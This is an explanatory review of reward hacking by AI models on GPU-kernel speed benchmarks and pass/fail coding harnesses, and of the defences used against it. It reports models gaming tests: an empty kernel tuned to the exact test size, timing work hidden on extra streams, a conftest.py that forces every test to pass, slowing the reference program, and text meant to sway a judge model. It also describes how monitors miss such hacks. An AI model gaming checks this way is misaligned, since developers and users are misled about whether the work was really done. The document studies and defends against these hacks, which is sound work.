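### The least possible time

A graphics processor must read a kernel's inputs from memory and write back the result, and its memory can move only a limited number of bytes per second. Dividing the number of bytes read and written by that maximum rate gives a time that no kernel can beat without exploiting a loophole.

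KernelBench's ReLU task is a simple example. According to *KernelBench-Verified*, its input is a table of 4,096 by 393,216 numbers, or about 1.61 billion, and each number takes up four bytes. Reading them all moves 6.44 gigabytes, and writing the answers moves another 6.44. The memory of NVIDIA's H100 processor moves 3.35 terabytes per second, so

least time = 12.9 GB / 3.35 TB/s = 3.85 milliseconds.

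*KernelBench v0.1*, an update from the benchmark's developers at Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, gives PyTorch's time for ReLU on an H100 as 6.97 milliseconds. If the input is the same size, a kernel that exploits no loopholes can be at most 1.8 times as fast as PyTorch's.

GPT-5.5's empty kernel had a reported speedup of 374 on the newer H200, which can move 4.8 terabytes per second and so needs at least 2.7 milliseconds to move the data. Even if PyTorch took the full 6.97 milliseconds on the H200, that speedup would put the kernel's time at 0.019 milliseconds, less than 1/140 of the minimum.

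Some tasks need so much arithmetic that memory isn't the bottleneck. For these, the harness also divides the number of operations by the processor's arithmetic rate and uses the longer of the two times. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab gives the example of multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices of 16-bit numbers on an H100. The arithmetic takes at least 0.138 milliseconds and the memory traffic only 0.029, so any measured time below 0.138 milliseconds is suspect.

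The empty kernel exploited the correctness tests, but it can be detected by its impossible speed. A developer could time the code to catch such exploits while still rewarding only correctness.

A seemingly impossible time isn't always the result of a hack. If the harness calculates the limit from the reference program's arithmetic, an honest kernel can beat it by finding a shortcut. The 64-fold speedup for diagonal matrices might be an example. NVIDIA's tool for *SOL-ExecBench* uses only the shapes of the inputs, so it can't allow for shortcuts that depend on their values. Three other KernelBench tasks produce zeros for every input, so a kernel that just returns zeros is correct and has a measured speedup of 30 to 200 times. *KernelBench-Verified* dropped those tasks.

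### Fakes that stay within the limit

A fake speedup of 1.5 on the ReLU task would imply a time of 4.65 milliseconds, well above the 3.85-millisecond limit. A slower reference program leaves room for larger fake speedups. In *SOL-ExecBench*, a kernel could be ten times as fast as PyTorch and still take more than ten times the least possible time. On such a task, even a fake speedup of 50 would look physically possible. Modest fakes may also be the most common kind in ordinary software, since stricter speed thresholds lowered the share of hacks in GSO.

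Reduced precision is even harder to catch because the speedup is real. NVIDIA's recent processors have a mode called TF32, which multiplies matrices with fewer digits and can be up to eight times as fast. PyTorch leaves it off by default for matrix multiplication. A kernel that switches it on runs faster than a reference that leaves it off, and the small errors usually pass the correctness check.

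*KernelBench-Verified* measures how much this matters by turning on TF32 for the reference as well. On Level 2 tasks, GPT-5.5's average speedup fell from 1.67 to 0.88. Stricter correctness tests lowered it only slightly more, to 0.85. Most of the apparent gain therefore came from an unfair comparison that neither a hardware limit nor a hidden test would detect. It is debatable whether the model cheated, since many engineers would turn on the same setting.

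### CUDA-L1's repairs

The main repair in *CUDA-L1* deals with work hidden on extra streams. The harness now makes the main stream wait for the others before it records the end time:

```python
start.record()                       # time stamp on the main stream
output = candidate(x)                # run the model's code
for stream in extra_streams:
    main_stream.wait_stream(stream)  # wait for the hidden work
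end.record()                         # time stamp on the main stream
```

After the fix, a kernel that takes 10 milliseconds is timed at 10 milliseconds whichever stream it runs on. The fix works only if the harness tracks every extra stream. NVIDIA's harness for *SOL-ExecBench* bans extra streams, which also rules out some legitimate uses.

The *CUDA-L1* harness guards against delayed computation by checking, before the clock stops, that the output is an ordinary PyTorch array backed by real memory. As described earlier, it also remeasures suspicious speedups on a second processor, but this is better at catching timing noise than hacks.

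The developers added a check on the code itself. After a sharp jump in reward, a second model inspects the new kernel for signs of hacking. Its input also includes the three most similar cases from a database of known hacks, which the developers expand as they find more.

This inspection relies on hacks producing unusually large rewards. It would miss a hack that raised the reward by 10%, because so small an increase wouldn't prompt the second model to check. *CUDA-L1* doesn't report how many hacks occurred after the repairs, so it's hard to say how well the repairs worked.

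### When every pass looks the same

A pass/fail reward gives no such warning, so a developer has to look elsewhere for evidence of hacking. Each of the usual defences stops some hacks and misses others.

| Defence | Stops | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests with new inputs | Hard-coded answers, the empty ReLU kernel | Copied fixes, early exits, altered test reports |
| Keeping the test files out of reach, or restoring them before scoring | Edited or deleted tests | New files that change the test report |
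| Running the grader in a separate process | Early exits, always-equal objects, altered reports | Hard-coded answers, copied fixes |
| A second model that reviews the attempt | Copied fixes and other familiar hacks | Unfamiliar or well-disguised hacks |

*KernelBench-Verified* runs each kernel on the original inputs and then, as hidden tests, on the same inputs multiplied by 3, 0.01 and −1. The negative inputs exposed the empty ReLU kernel. A test that changed only the input's size would have missed it, because GPT-5.5's code returned the input unchanged only for the exact size in the benchmark and ran a real kernel for any other. On 35 of the 250 tasks, at least one of seven models wrote a kernel that passed the original test but failed a hidden one. Some of these failures were numerical mistakes rather than hacks.

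Kernels are unusually easy to test this way because the reference program gives the right answer for any new input. Software repairs need tests that someone wrote with the bug in mind. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examined 873 attempts from a training set for software repair. In 19.4%, the patch passed its tests but behaved differently from the real fix in a case described in the bug report. In a sample from another dataset, NVIDIA's Open-SWE-Traces, 2.3% of rewarded attempts were wrong fixes. Many of these patches may be honest mistakes, but they all count as successes under the reward.

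Adding tests can also penalise correct work. When language models wrote extra tests to catch the wrong patches, 61.9% of those tests also failed the correct patch, so a developer would need to check them before using them.

**Protected test files.** An agent can still fake a pass after the tests are hidden and restored if the harness lets other files influence the result. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this on SWE-bench. The benchmark restores the specified test files before scoring but leaves any new file the agent has created. A nine-line `conftest.py` can therefore change every reported result to a pass without editing a test.

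The model's code can't tamper with the comparison if a separate process receives only the model's answers and checks them itself. This also works for timers. *RealisticTritonBench* runs the programs that measure speed and accuracy in separate processes, so a kernel can't alter them. Repairs to existing software are harder to separate from their tests, because the tests often call the project's internal functions and so must run in the same process as the model's code.

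Catching copied fixes requires reviewing how each fix was produced. *The Verification Horizon*, from the Qwen team, describes training in which a model monitored each attempt's commands, network use and file changes, and reduced the reward for suspicious steps. Across three versions of SWE-bench, passes that triggered the monitor fell from 28.6% of attempts without monitored training to 0.6% with it, while clean passes rose from 40.2% to 60.5%.

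The total pass rate fell from 68.8% to 61.1%, so a developer who looked only at the test results would have preferred the model that hacked more. The 0.6% figure for hacks is probably too low, because the monitor used to train the model also counted its hacks. Any shortcut that the monitor doesn't detect counts as a clean pass.

Another weakness of judges that rely on a model's written reasoning is that the reasoning doesn't always justify the exploit. Among models whose reasoning was available, Thaman found that 72% of exploits included an explicit justification, so a judge would find none in the other 28%. Wang and colleagues add that a submission may contain text meant to persuade the judge to give it a better score.

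### A hardened benchmark

Thaman also tested what happens when a developer applies several defences together. The baseline copied common practice, with grading scripts and other helpful files near the agent's workspace. The hardened version made four changes:

- It removed files that the task didn't need.
- It randomised file names, or gave each task a unique code that had to appear in later files.
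- It checked that the agent had really done each step.
- It ran the grader outside the sandbox, with strict rules for the format of answers.

The share of runs with an exploit fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate went from 83.2% to 82.8%. In the log task where o3 had copied a ready-made list, it did the work honestly once the file was gone. Models that can do a task honestly may often do so when the shortcut is removed, which would explain why the success rate barely fell.

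Each change on its own lowered the exploit rate to between 3.8% and 5.2%. The grader's new boundaries helped most and the randomisation least. Thaman doesn't split the hardened results by task family, so we can't tell whether the performance tasks became safer than the others. Even a split would be weak evidence about speed rewards, since the performance tasks give no extra credit for going faster.

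The 0.8% counts only exploits that the benchmark's fixed rules can detect. Thaman expects further hardening to bring diminishing returns as models find subtler exploits.

### New exploits after each patch

The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab, which developed KernelBench, is more pessimistic. It reports that when it patches known exploits, "new ones emerge, often even harder to detect". The lab recommends that people carefully inspect any high-scoring kernel, even after running every automatic check. NVIDIA similarly has a person review each kernel before it becomes a new baseline in *SOL-ExecBench*.

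Only one of the four common hacks the lab lists involves the timer. The others are calling library routines, writing a kernel and never calling it, and leaving the reference's answer in memory for the harness to read. All three would also earn a pass/fail reward, so the warning applies to kernel harnesses in general.

Developers of pass/fail harnesses report the same pattern. The Qwen team had removed later commits from its repositories and cut off the network where tasks didn't need it, yet its models still found shortcuts. So after each stretch of training, an agent looked for new tricks, and the team added the recurring ones to the monitor's list. Xiaomi's repeated rounds of attack and repair had the same purpose.

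Wang and colleagues measured how well such patches work. Their auditing agent read the code of ten benchmarks and wrote exploits for them, which earned near-perfect scores on nine without solving any tasks. A second agent then patched the flaws, which stopped almost all the original exploits. But when the auditing agent tried again, the share of tasks it could hack had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, which both use pass/fail tests, remained highly vulnerable.

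Those two benchmarks let the agent's changes affect the place where the tests run, and the researchers argue that such a design needs rebuilding rather than patching. After three rounds of patches, the four better-designed benchmarks fell below 10%. One of them, SWE-bench Pro, also uses pass/fail tests, so repeated patching can work for that kind of reward. These figures measure what a determined attacker can do with access to the benchmark's code, so they are weak evidence of how often a model in training would find the same flaws.

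### The same repair method on both rewards

*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to comparing repaired speed harnesses with repaired pass/fail harnesses. It uses the same method on KernelBench, which scores speed, and on Terminal Bench, whose command-line tasks have pass/fail tests. One model attacks the harness and another patches it. The patch becomes permanent only after an honest solution passes, and then the process repeats.

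A weaker model, Gemini 3 Flash, made the patches, and stronger models tested the result. The researchers told these models to cheat, so the table measures how often an attack works, not how often a model would choose to try one.

| Test | KernelBench before | KernelBench after | Terminal Bench before | Terminal Bench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, told of a known exploit | 62% | 0% | 50% | 39% |
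| Gemini 3.1 Pro, no hint | 76% | 0% | 39% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, no hint | 61% | 0% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Honest attempts by Gemini 3.1 Pro that passed | 98% | 98% | 76% | 65% |

The patches to the speed harness stopped very large fake speedups, but the zeros don't show how many smaller ones would get through. They may therefore overstate how much easier the speed harness was to repair. An attack on KernelBench counted as a success only if it reported a speedup of at least 12x. Zhong and colleagues chose that threshold partly because a few kernels had reached 10x to 12x through TF32, which they considered arguably legitimate. A fake speedup of 3x would have counted as a failed attack, although it would earn the maximum under Liu and colleagues' capped reward.

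The two benchmarks also differ in how much needs patching. The 100 KernelBench tasks in the experiment share one test harness, so a patch made for one task protects them all. The researchers ran the final tests on just one task, and every patch that protected it came from work on other tasks. Terminal Bench's 77 tasks each have their own tests, and its higher attack rates may reflect that variety more than the pass/fail reward.

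The patches also caused both benchmarks to reject honest solutions. On Terminal Bench, the share of honest attempts that passed fell by 11 percentage points. One patch checked a program's gradients against a reference, which rejected honest solutions that used a slightly different method. On KernelBench, the finished harness at first rejected every honest kernel in the test because it blocked PyTorch's standard way of loading custom code. This fault went unnoticed because the reference solution used to check the patches never loaded code that way. Zhong and colleagues had to relax two of the patches to get the 98% in the table.

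The attacking model was still finding new exploits on KernelBench when the experiment ended. In one, it searched the computer's memory for the reference program and made it do useless multiplications before each timed run. This slowed the reference so much that the harness reported a speedup of 93,862 times. Checking whether the model's own kernel ran faster than the hardware allows would not catch this, because that kernel's time is genuine. A speedup that large would attract attention, but one from slowing the reference by 30% might not. The repaired harness runs the reference in a separate process.

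### What repaired harnesses still let through

The best count of hacks in a repaired kernel harness comes from *KernelBench-Verified*. After it added the hidden tests and the faster reference, 453 kernels still beat PyTorch. Two models reviewed the code and agreed on six suspects, and people confirmed four of them as hacks, or 0.9% of the 453. *KernelBench-Verified* then removed the test inputs from the prompt and regenerated those kernels, and none of the four hacks still worked. The review looked for kernels tailored to the test inputs, so it could have missed modest timing hacks.

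If the correctness check is sound, most of the remaining hacks in a speed harness are correct kernels with exaggerated speedups. The user gets working code, but training still rewards exaggerated speedups over honest work. A repaired pass/fail harness for software, by contrast, can still accept a wrong patch if its tests don't cover the error, or a copied fix if its monitor doesn't detect the copying.

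For some pass/fail tasks, no better test is possible without rebuilding the environment. One Terminal Bench task asks the agent to destroy a file by overwriting it several times. Inside the sandbox, the result looks the same as if the agent had deleted the file.
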